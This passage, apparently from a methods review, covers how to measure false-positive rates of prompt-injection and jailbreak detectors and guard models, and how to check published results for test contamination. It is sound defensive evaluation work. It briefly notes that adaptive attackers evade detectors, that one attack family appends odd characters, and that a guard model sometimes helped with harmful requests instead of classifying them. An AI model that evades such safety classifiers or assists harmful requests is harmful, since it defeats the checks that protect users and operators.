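The limit of 2.95% assumes 100 new and independent prompts. Suppose an overlap search finds that 40 of them were also in the training data. Only the other 60 count, and the limit for 0 false positives in 60 prompts is 4.9%.

Shared templates have a similar effect. Suppose the 100 prompts came from 20 templates with five prompts each. If the detector flags one prompt from a template, it is more likely to flag the other four. A correlation of 0 would mean that the outcomes were independent, and a correlation of 1 that the detector always treated all five alike. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

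design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 100 prompts then count as about 33, and the limit rises to just under 9%.

Kaur warns that this is only a rough method, because the design effect corrects the variance of the rate and not the chance of a clean result. A more exact approach is the beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own FPR and the rates vary between templates according to a beta distribution. It gives a lower limit in this case:

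| Assumption about the 100 clean prompts | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| All independent | 2.95% |
| Correlation 0.5, beta-binomial model | 6.4% |
| Correlation 0.5, counted as 33 prompts | 8.6% |
| Detector treats all five prompts from a template alike | 13.9% |

An evaluator cannot estimate the correlation between errors from a test with no false positives. The evaluator can estimate it from a development set that does contain some, or assume the worst case and count templates instead of prompts. Clustered standard errors, a common correction for related items, do not help here because they give an interval of zero width when there are no false positives. Bowyer and colleagues also found that they gave unreliable intervals on small datasets.

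Running the same prompts several times does not add independent evidence either. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses. The count gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts, but readers cannot work out the share of responses. Likewise, if a detector's output varies between runs, running it five times on 100 benign prompts produces 500 verdicts but still tests only 100 prompts.

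### Comparing two detectors

Suppose a second detector flags three of the same 100 benign prompts. The upper limit on its false-positive rate is 7.6%, and the invented detector's is 2.95%, but comparing these limits does not show whether the two rates differ.

Because both detectors judged the same prompts, the evaluator can use McNemar's exact test, a paired test that considers only the prompts on which the detectors disagree. If the two are equally prone to false positives, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either detector. Here all three disagreements favour the invented detector. The chance that all three would favour one detector or the other is 2 × 0.5^3, so *p* = 0.25.

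A gap of this size is therefore weak evidence that the invented detector is better, although it does not show that the two are equal. Six disagreements, all in the same direction, would give *p* = 0.03, below the usual 5% level. If the true false-positive rates were 0% and 3%, the evaluator would need about 260 prompts for an 80% chance of at least six such disagreements.

The paired test needs each detector's verdict on each prompt, which papers rarely publish. Chen compared COGNIT-Guard's one false positive with 14 for an older type of classifier, using a test designed for separate samples although both had judged the same 238 prompts. The conclusion still holds under the paired test, which gives *p* = 0.0002 if the older classifier also flagged the prompt that COGNIT-Guard got wrong, and *p* = 0.001 if it did not.

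The totals are also enough to test two of the comparisons in *HE-Guardrail*. JBShield flagged nothing on OR-Bench, so every prompt another detector flagged is a disagreement between the two. Llama Guard's 22 false positives give a *p* below one in a million. GradSafe's two give *p* = 0.5, so the test gives no good reason to rank JBShield above GradSafe on false positives.

Detecting a small difference between two false-positive rates takes far more data than setting an upper limit on one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 prompts with no false positives are enough to support a rate below 1%. The 3,700 figure assumes that each system receives different prompts. Testing both systems on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because systems tend to make some of the same errors.

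### Errors that no interval covers

All these intervals measure only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of prompts, and they don't account for labeling errors. Suppose five of the 100 "benign" prompts are really attacks. If the detector flags only those five, the evaluator will report an FPR of 5% with an upper limit of 10.2%, even though the detector flagged none of the 95 benign prompts. If the detector misses all five, the evaluator will count five missed attacks as correct decisions.

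Adding prompts does not correct for wrong labels. If 1% of the prompts labelled benign are attacks, a perfect detector will show an FPR of about 1% however large the test set is. To support a claim of a 0.1% FPR, the evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 prompts with almost no labelling errors.

The limits also assume a single detector chosen before the test. An evaluator who tries ten versions and reports the best can correct for this by dividing the 5% error by ten, which raises the limit for 0 false positives in 100 samples from 2.95% to 5.2%.

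Finally, each limit applies only to the population the prompts came from. If the detector flags none of 3,000 office emails, that result puts no limit on how often it flags security articles that quote attacks.

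## From the benign test set to live traffic

A detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and the inputs it is tested on. An evaluator who wants to predict how often it will interrupt legitimate users needs to test it on benign prompts that resemble theirs. Predicting what fraction of its flags will be correct also requires knowing how rare attacks are in live traffic.

### One detector, several false-positive rates

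Corll's Mirror detector flagged 31 of the 276 benign prompts in its final holdout (11.2%, two-sided Wilson interval 8.0% to 15.5%) and 51.9% of the hard benign set, which consists of security documents. PromptGuard 2 flagged 14 of the 276 prompts (5.1%) and 21.3% of the security documents. Both detectors were more than four times as likely to flag a security document as an ordinary benign prompt, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

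Mirror's detector scores short runs of characters, so it scores an attack quoted in a white paper much like a real one. PromptGuard 2, a neural network that takes more account of context, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Corll gives the number of security documents as 2,386, which is also the size of an older Mirror holdout that contained attacks, and does not explain the coincidence. The matching number may be a copying error, but it makes the 51.9% less certain than the 11.2%.

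Fomin ran a larger version of PromptGuard 2 on five collections of benign text and found a false positive rate of 0.4%. A buyer could therefore read that PromptGuard 2 has a false positive rate of 0.4%, 5.1% or 21.3%, depending on the benign set.

Fomin's own probes varied even more between those five collections:

| Benign dataset | Contents | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Instructions and questions | 0.4% |
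| OpenOrca | Instructions and questions | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Examples of prompt engineering | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | Mixed prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron | Company emails | 17.4% |

These are LODO results at a threshold of 0.5. With Enron in the training data, the FPR on its test emails was only 0.8%. A likely reason for the difference is that the other emails in Fomin's collection come mostly from sets of injection attacks, so a probe trained without Enron can learn to associate emails with attacks. The pattern also held for a much larger LLM, Llama-3.3-70B, where probes flagged at most 0.3% of Dolly prompts but 13.5% to 19.5% of Enron emails, depending on the layer.

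An average over several populations can hide a failure on one of them. When Fomin used Llama as a detector and told it to act as a security analyst, its FPR was 18.9% overall but 91.1% on the benign emails in BIPIA, which makes it unusable for protecting an email assistant.

Jacob and colleagues measured a smaller shift between two kinds of traffic that a public LLM service receives, chat messages typed by people and requests assembled by applications. They set thresholds for their detector, PromptShield, on application requests and then applied them to benign chat messages. The threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on application requests flagged 1.61% of the chat messages, and the one that gave an FPR of 0.05% flagged 0.06%.

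They also trained a version without chat messages. At the stricter threshold, it flagged 0.32% of benign chats, more than six times its target, but caught 70.9% of the injections in application requests, compared with 53.7% for the full version. A company that runs only one application might reasonably prefer this version, but a provider that also serves a chatbot would not.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

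The population of prompts also matters when developers choose a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four read the LLM's internal signals, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, flags text that is improbable as ordinary language. The study set each detector's threshold for a 5% FPR, first on 200 Dolly prompts and then on about 1,000 real user prompts from ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations. It measured the resulting FPR on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and 500 from WildChat, another log of real conversations.

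The next table shows the results for the linear probe, the detector most like Fomin's. Detection is the average over twelve families of jailbreak.

| LLM | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
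| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With the Dolly threshold, the probe flagged two to five times as many real user prompts as intended. The other detectors had the same problem. On ToxicChat, the FPR was 11.6% to 27.2% for MTK, which compares a prompt's internal signals with those of known harmful and harmless examples, and 7.8% to 30.4% for GradSafe. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and LLM had an FPR above 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught only 3.7% of the attacks.

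The source of the prompts used to set the threshold mattered more than their number. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that using only 200 prompts would rarely push the measured FPR above about 9% by chance, and most of the results were higher than that. They also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample, and the FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold.

Part of the explanation is a form of leakage. MTK and the probe had used other Dolly prompts as benign examples during training, so they gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, and the resulting threshold was too low for other prompts. Leakage cannot explain everything, because windowed perplexity was not trained on Dolly and still had an FPR of 12.2% to 17.4% on ToxicChat. Real users also write less tidily than people writing prompts for an instruction dataset. Some of the excess false positives on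 WildChat could be attacks that its automatic labelling marked as benign, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat largely corrected the FPR. MTK then flagged between 3.2% and 5.4% of the held-out ToxicChat prompts, but its detection rate fell to an average of 55% to 74%, depending on the LLM. Much of the probe's earlier detection rate had also come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

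A small error in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, which adds a string of odd characters to a request, MTK caught 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. On 500 benign prompts, those two rates differ by 11 false positives. At a target FPR of 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any LLM. All the attacks were published ones, so an attacker who adapted to the detectors would probably evade them more often.

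### When attacks are rare

Most benchmarks contain about as many attacks as benign prompts, or more, but nearly all requests to a real product are harmless. On such traffic, even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than correct flags. In 1999, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection and concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do.

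If attacks make up a share *a* of all requests, and the detector has a detection rate *d* and an FPR *f*, the share of its flags that are right (its precision) is

*a* × *d* ÷ (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. The invented detector catches 86.7% of new attacks, so it flags 867 of them. The number of false alarms depends on its FPR:

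| FPR | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are right | Chance of 0 false positives in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 46% | 90% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% | 37% |
| 2.95% | about 29,500 | 3% | 5% |

The detector flagged none of its 100 benign test prompts, which is compatible with every row. A person reviewing the flags might therefore find an attack in nine out of ten of them, or in only about one in 35.

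Better detection would hardly help, because catching all 1,000 attacks at an FPR of 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags only from 46% to 50%. At the original detection rate, the FPR has to be below about 0.087% for at least half the flags to be correct. To support a claim that the FPR is that low, an evaluator would need to test about 3,450 benign prompts without a false positive.

The same arithmetic applies to published precision, which depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Corll reports 88.5% precision for Mirror on a holdout in which 47% of the prompts are attacks. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be below 1%. Corll designed Mirror as a first filter that passes suspicious requests to slower checks, so a false positive uses some computing time but does not itself cause a refusal. Mirror would still send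 about 112,000 harmless requests a day to those checks.

Jacob and colleagues cite this problem as the reason for testing PromptShield at very low FPRs. The next table applies their results to the same million requests:

| FPR | Injections caught | Attacks flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
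| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

Cutting the FPR to a twentieth of its value halves the detection rate, and about half the flags are still wrong. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best earlier detector was the original PromptGuard, which caught only 9.4% of the injections, so PromptShield was a large improvement on this benchmark.

The lowest row is the least reliable. The test had about 24,000 prompts, including the attacks, so an FPR of 0.05% corresponds to at most 12 false positives. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on those same prompts and found that results at very low FPRs varied with the choice of validation data. A version trained on a quarter of the data did worse than the full version at every higher FPR but caught slightly more attacks at 0.05% (50.7%), which is probably noise.

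### A benign set that resembles the traffic

The best source of benign test prompts is the traffic the detector will handle. An evaluator can build a set from it as follows:

1. Draw requests at random from a recent period, at the point where the detector will run. If an existing filter has already blocked some requests, include those too, because they are the ones a new detector is most likely to flag.
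2. Use only traffic that the company's privacy terms allow, limit access to a few people and delete the sample by a fixed date.
3. Run the detector on the original text, inside the company's own systems, but remove names, addresses and passwords before anyone reads it. Replacing them before the test could change the detector's scores.
4. Have people who have not seen the verdicts label the requests, and take out the attacks.
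5. Collect a separate set of hard benign prompts, such as security articles, and estimate how common each kind is in the traffic.

Sampling by request gives heavy users more weight than sampling by user. Request sampling estimates the share of requests the detector will wrongly flag, while user sampling is better for estimating how many people will notice these errors.

If hard prompts make up 2% of live traffic, a random sample of 1,000 requests will contain only about 20 of them. The evaluator should therefore test hard and ordinary prompts separately, publish both rates, and average them, weighting each rate by that kind of prompt's share of the traffic.

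Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary benign prompts and 20% of hard benign ones. In a product where 2% of benign requests are hard, its FPR is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.5%, and the hard prompts cause four fifths of the false alarms. At a security company where 30% of benign requests are hard, the FPR is about 6%. An evaluator who pooled the results from 500 prompts of each kind would report about 10%, which is too high for both.

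Many published averages have this fault. Fomin's overall FPR of 6.8% weights each dataset by its size, which was mostly determined by a limit of 10,000 prompts per dataset. Enron supplied about a quarter of the benign prompts and over 60% of the false positives. If a product's traffic were 5% emails like Enron's and 95% requests like Dolly's, the rates measured on those two datasets would give an overall FPR of about 1.3%.

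In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported results for ordinary and hard prompts separately. They tested classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block requests about chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger on harmless chemistry questions from users and science exams, so the 0.38-point figure is a poor guide for people who mostly ask about chemistry, such as chemistry teachers.

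### Running the detector silently

Before a detector blocks anything, a company can run it on live traffic and only record what it would have flagged, which is called shadow deployment. This needs few or no labels when almost all requests are benign, because the overall flag rate then puts a ceiling on the FPR.

If the detector flags a share *q* of all requests, then *q* = *a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*. The detection rate *d* is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, so the FPR lies between

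(*q* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) and *q* ÷ (1 − *a*)

with zero as the minimum if the first expression is negative. Suppose the detector flags 0.5% of requests and attacks make up 0.1%. Its FPR is then between 0.40% and 0.5005%. If it flags only 0.05%, the ceiling is just as tight, at 0.05005%, but the FPR could be anywhere below that, since all the flagged requests might be attacks.

Labelling a random sample of the flagged requests narrows the range. In the example with a million requests and an FPR of 0.1%, the detector flags 1,866. If reviewers read 200 of these and find that 107 are harmless, the estimated FPR is 0.1866% × 107 ÷ 200 ÷ 0.999, which is 0.1%. Finding 107 false positives in a random sample of all requests would mean labelling about 107,000 requests.

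A silent run also includes kinds of request that nobody thought to put in a test set. It should last long enough to cover weekends and any regular peaks in traffic. The evaluator should count flags by product and language, since an overall rate can hide a problem in a single product or language. One application that sends the same template all day can produce thousands of identical false alarms.

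The method does not measure missed attacks. Once the detector starts blocking, legitimate users may also rephrase their requests and attackers may try new ones. Developers who adjust the threshold after reading the flagged requests need traffic from a later period to measure the new FPR.

### Refusal rates from Anthropic

Anthropic has published some of the few production figures for a safety classifier. The first system Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, but it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with the same set of rules refused about 1.74%, and a version covering only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

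*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the activations of the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe can flag so much more traffic because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

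Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
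| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with it | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the earlier 0.38. The system in the first row, a newer version of the same design, is a closer comparison, and the drop from it is about 32%. Two of the other systems refused less than the final one, though they cost far more to run. The final system's security advantage is also uncertain. If it had the third system's rate of vulnerabilities, testers would still have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

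The announcement also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The difference is small if attacks are rare, because the flag rate is then an upper bound on the FPR. However, the paper does not report how many flagged queries were harmful, so the true FPR could be much lower.

Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and both systems refused a smaller share of queries in production. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set on Dolly produced far more false positives than intended on real conversations. The rate measured on a public dataset can therefore be higher or lower than the rate on live traffic, and only a test on that traffic shows which.

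The 0.05% figures from PromptShield and Anthropic are not comparable. PromptShield's is a target for a general injection detector on labelled benchmark prompts, while Anthropic's is a flag rate on unlabelled traffic for a narrow group of weapons topics that few people ask about. PromptShield's benchmark and code are public, so others can repeat the test. Anthropic's production figures are self-reported, and outsiders have no access to the traffic they came from.

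## Checking a published result when the training data are closed

Few developers of safety classifiers publish everything they trained on. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, Protect AI's injection detector, gives the number of training datasets under each licence, 22 in total, but names only seven. An outsider can search those seven for copies of test prompts, but not the other 15 or the attacks that Protect AI wrote itself.

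An outsider can still check the published scores against each other. Protect AI reports that its detector had an accuracy of 95.25%, a precision of 91.59% and a detection rate of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from unnamed datasets it had not been trained on. The model card gives no FPR, but these figures imply that the test had about 10,090 attacks and 9,910 benign prompts, and that the detector flagged about 920 of the benign ones, an FPR of about 9.3%.

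### Five outside checks

Arithmetic cannot show whether the detector had seen the test prompts, but five other checks can give some evidence without access to the training data.

| Check | Access needed | What else could produce a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts matched to the old ones | The detector's verdicts | The new prompts are harder, or their labels more debatable |
| Prompts dated before and after the detector's release | Verdicts and reliable dates | Attacks have changed over time |
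| Reworded test prompts | Verdicts | The rewording removed phrases that mark the prompt as an attack |
| Order-based likelihood test | The probability that the model assigns to a given text | The benchmark's published order is not random |
| Exchange of keyed hashes | The developer's cooperation | Both sides contain the same stock phrases |

The first three checks rely on a drop in the score, which has many possible causes. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of prompts missed more attacks in later months, though nothing had leaked. An evaluator can allow for this by testing a second detector known not to have trained on either set of prompts.

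Suppose the suspect detector catches 95% of the old attacks and 80% of the new ones, while the reference detector catches 85% and 78%. The reference detector's rate falls by 7 points, so only 8 points of the suspect's 15-point drop need another explanation. With 400 attacks in each set, the margin of error on those 8 points would be about 7 points if the two detectors' errors were unrelated. Even a clearly larger drop would not prove that the suspect was trained on the old attacks themselves, because its developers may have used other prompts in the same style.

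A detector that trained on a test prompt may also do better on paraphrases of it, so a small drop in score after rewording does not rule out contamination.

The order-based test comes from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren and colleagues, 2023). Language models tend to memorise the order of examples as well as their content. If the order of a benchmark's rows is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should find every order about equally likely. In its simplest form, the test has three steps:

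1. Calculate the probability that the model assigns to the benchmark in its published order.
2. Shuffle the rows, calculate the probability again, and repeat this 999 times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as probable as the published one. If there are none, the *p*-value is 1 in 1,000.

Oren and colleagues' test could detect contamination in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, with test sets of only 1,000 examples and datasets that appeared only a few times in the training data. It requires no access to the training data or the weights, but the model must report the probability of a text. The test could work on a guard model that generates its verdict as text, but not on Protect AI's detector, which returns only scores for its two classes.

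If a benchmark lists its prompts by category, the test will flag even a clean model as contaminated, because neighbouring prompts resemble each other. The evaluator can prevent this by shuffling only within categories. A negative result is also weak evidence that a safety classifier is clean. Developers usually shuffle the rows during fine-tuning and present each one separately, so the classifier could memorise every prompt without learning the published order.

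The hash exchange is the only one of the five that counts copies directly. The developer and the evaluator agree on a normalisation recipe and a secret key, and each uses them to hash its own prompts. They send only the digests to a neutral party, which reports the number of matches but does not have the key.

A count of zero could mean that the developer left out rows or applied the recipe differently. The neutral party can test for this with digests of rows from datasets the developer has named. If Protect AI took part, for example, the rows it used from the named jackhhao jailbreak dataset should produce matches.

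### Ten guard models on public and novel prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used the first of these checks. He tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 he wrote for the study, but did not match the two sets. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%.

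This is a drop of 57.2 percentage points, or a relative drop of 63%. Young usually gives it in points but once calls it a "57.2% performance degradation", which readers could mistake for the relative figure. Sampling error cannot explain the drop, since Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the 145 novel prompts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 27% to 42%.

However, the two sets differ in their share of benign prompts. The counts in Young's error analysis imply that the public set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 benign ones, while the novel set had 135 and 10. A model that flags almost nothing would therefore score much better on the public set. Combining these counts with the published accuracies gives each model's detection rate on the two sets. The rates are ranges because Young does not report how many of the ten novel benign prompts each model let through.

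| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is still at least 53 points. LlamaGuard's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears, because the model missed most attacks in both sets and its higher accuracy on the public set came from the benign prompts.

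Young describes IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the model that generalised best, since its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it correctly flagged only about half the harmful prompts in either set. It let through only 12.5% of all the harmful prompts, so more than a third of its answers to them must have been neither a correct flag nor a pass. In some of those answers, the model helped with the request instead of classifying it.

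The sets also differ in difficulty. Some public prompts openly ask for malware, while many of the novel ones ask for something sensitive in the language of business or research. One is written as if by a supplier's employee who wants to check some information, and it asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Another asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many reviewers would call harmless.

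Difficulty strongly affects error rates even among public prompts. Across all ten models, the error rate was 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet but no more than 28% on any category of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Both sources were available to developers, so publication alone cannot explain the difference.

Qwen3Guard may well have been trained on some of the public prompts, since many of the jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023 and developers have good reason to train on known attacks. The study cannot distinguish the effect of such contamination from weakness against a new style of attack. Young acknowledges that contamination is unproven and that he may have favoured attack styles he expected to succeed.

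A better comparison would pair each public prompt with a new one that has the same label, kind of request, framing and length. People who have not seen any of the classifier's verdicts would rate the difficulty of both prompts. The evaluator would need about 200 attacks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of attacks the classifier catches.

The evaluator would also need to use each model's intended input template. When Young tried seven templates on Google's ShieldGemma-2B, its accuracy on the same 1,445 prompts ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The choice of template can therefore change a score by about 20 points even when no test data have leaked.

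### Did Protect AI's detector memorise a benchmark?

*GuardNet* goes further than Young and treats the perfect F1 of Protect AI's detector on one test set as evidence of memorisation. That set had only 50 prompts, which an LLM had generated for the study. The detector's F1 was 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors. The paper attributes this score to a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

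But the two sets cover different tasks. The 50 generated prompts included injections and jailbreaks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced JBB-Behaviors, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same topics. One harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and its benign counterpart is for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Neither is an attempt to override an application's instructions, so an injection detector should let both through.

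The benchmark's name may have caused the confusion. Chao and colleagues maintain a separate repository of jailbreak prompts, which attackers produced by rewriting plain requests like those in GuardNet's test. The jailbreaks would also have been an unfair test, since Protect AI states on its model card that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks".

The detector also caught no harmful requests in Fomin's comparison, though it caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks and all of the attempts to extract a password, with an FPR of 4.2%. Fomin took the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and about 45% of the harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors come from the same two lists and a related competition. A detector with no memory of any test set should therefore score close to zero on JBB-Behaviors.

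The dates do not support the claim about later attacks either. Chao and colleagues first released their paper around April 2024. The file history of Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* shows a first upload around the same month, and it is unclear which came first. The requests borrowed from AdvBench were already public in 2023.

The F1 of 0.000 also contradicts *GuardNet*'s description of the F1 scores in this comparison as the highest obtained at any threshold. On a set that is half attacks, a detector can always get an F1 of 0.667 by flagging everything, so 0.000 cannot be the maximum. It probably comes from a fixed threshold, at which the detector flagged about one benign prompt and no harmful ones. GuardNet's own F1 of 0.714 is only slightly better than flagging everything, and at the threshold that gives this score, it flagged 53% of the benign prompts.

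The task mismatch explains the fall to zero at least as well as memorisation does, and it also explains Fomin's result. The detector may still have seen some of the 50 generated prompts in some form, but a perfect score on so few prompts is weak evidence of copying. A detector that is right 95% of the time would get all 50 right in about 8% of tests.

Results from the injection task itself count more heavily against the detector. Fomin found that it caught only 8.0% of indirect injections, though the conversations had to be converted into plain text for it, which may have lowered the figure. *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, a model card from the small developer astoreyai, reports that the detector caught 36.7% of the attacks in Deepset's injection dataset before further training. These results suggest that the detector generalises poorly to some kinds of injection, but neither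 is evidence that it memorised a test.

### Test prompts in the pretraining data

Most detectors start from a language model that another company has trained on a large collection of web text, a stage called pretraining. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, consider it almost certain that the pretraining data of modern language models include public injection datasets such as Deepset, SafeGuard and BIPIA.

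A detector's developer cannot remove benchmark prompts from the base model's pretraining data. The developer downloads finished weights, usually without the training text, and no company would repeat the pretraining of a large model just to leave out a few thousand prompts. Deleting the same prompts from the fine-tuning data only prevents the model from being trained on them again.

Evidence about how often this happens is mixed and comes from ordinary benchmarks. Oren and colleagues applied their test to four publicly accessible language models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the same test to models with about 7 billion parameters. The test flagged four benchmarks, including the question-answering set XQUAD, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral at a significance level of 0.001.

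Neither study measured how much such exposure changes a safety classifier's score, and it is not obvious whether the score would rise or fall. A model trained on a page labelled as a collection of jailbreaks may have learned to associate the wording of those jailbreaks with attacks. If the training data contained only the text of an attack, the model may have learned nothing useful about the label. A detector that flags improbable text could do worse, because its model assigns a higher probability to an attack it has memorised.

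An experiment could measure how seeing unlabelled test prompts in pretraining affects a detector's scores on them. Researchers would continue pretraining two copies of a small model, adding the test prompts to the data for only one copy. They would then train both copies as detectors on the same data and compare their scores on those prompts.

Without such an experiment, the best protection is to test on prompts written after the language model's training data ends. A detector without a pretrained language model, such as Corll's Mirror, can serve as a reference for how hard those prompts are. If both detectors' scores fall equally on the later prompts, those prompts are probably harder. If only the pretrained detector's score falls, contamination becomes a more likely explanation. Two detectors built on the same language model share the same pretraining data, so contamination affects a comparison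 between them less than it affects either score alone.

### Gate AI's evaluation of its own product

In a preprint dated 27 May 2026, Goehausen and Sousa report testing Gate, their own detector, with five-fold cross-validation on 12,111 prompts combined from 16 public benchmarks. At its main threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of the attacks and flagged 1.0% of the benign prompts, for an F1 of 97.4%.

Other figures in the preprint imply that about 73% of the prompts were attacks, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 84.4%. The false positive rate was calculated from about 33 false positives among roughly 3,260 benign prompts.

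| Safeguard | What the preprint documents | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Five random folds by row for the main result | How much lower the score is when related rows stay together |
| Near-duplicates | MinHash on runs of five characters, with a Jaccard cut-off of about 0.8 | How many near-duplicates there were |
| Threshold | One threshold for every dataset, with an FPR of at most 1% | That the scored prompts did not influence the threshold |
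| Test data | The datasets, their sizes and a method for hashing them | That a rebuilt collection is the same, since no digest is printed |
| Detector | Its general design, a cascade of several classifiers | Its version, weights and settings |
| Product | A statement that the deployed model has had further training | That customers get similar results |

How the data are split matters most. Goehausen and Sousa ran a second cross-validation that kept near-duplicates in the same fold, and they describe the difference in F1 as an estimate of leakage, but the text does not give that difference. Near-duplicates could therefore have inflated the main result, and readers cannot tell by how much.

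Goehausen and Sousa give inconsistent accounts of how they chose the threshold. In one passage they write that they chose it on the same predictions they scored, subject to the 1% limit, and in another that they chose it on separate validation data. If the first account is right, their FPR has the same fault as the FPR that Jacob and colleagues reported for PromptShield.

They also shuffled the labels and scored Gate's existing predictions against them. The score fell to chance, which they take as confirmation that nothing had leaked. But this check can't detect leakage, because any fixed set of predictions would score at chance against shuffled labels, even if Gate had memorised the correct label of every test prompt.

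The reported F1 in this check, 84.44%, is exactly what a classifier would score by flagging every prompt. Gate flagged about 70% of the prompts at its main threshold, so those predictions should have scored about 72%. The published number must come from other predictions or another threshold.

Retraining on shuffled labels would be a better test for some faults, but it would miss leakage through copies unless each copy received the same shuffled label as its original.

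Similar results across the five folds, another claimed sign of a clean test, would also appear if the folds were equally contaminated, because random splitting spreads copies about evenly among them. The F1 scores all lay between 98.5% and 98.7%, although the best thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65.

Gate also had an advantage over its competitors. It ranked first on eight of the datasets, but the version tested on each fold had trained on the other four fifths of the same datasets. The competitors' scores came from other publications, and many of those detectors may never have trained on these sources. Goehausen and Sousa treat competitors' self-reported scores as upper limits because of possible overlap with training data. This precaution is sensible, and it applies to their own scores too. They ran LODO tests, which remove this advantage, but did not use them in the rankings.

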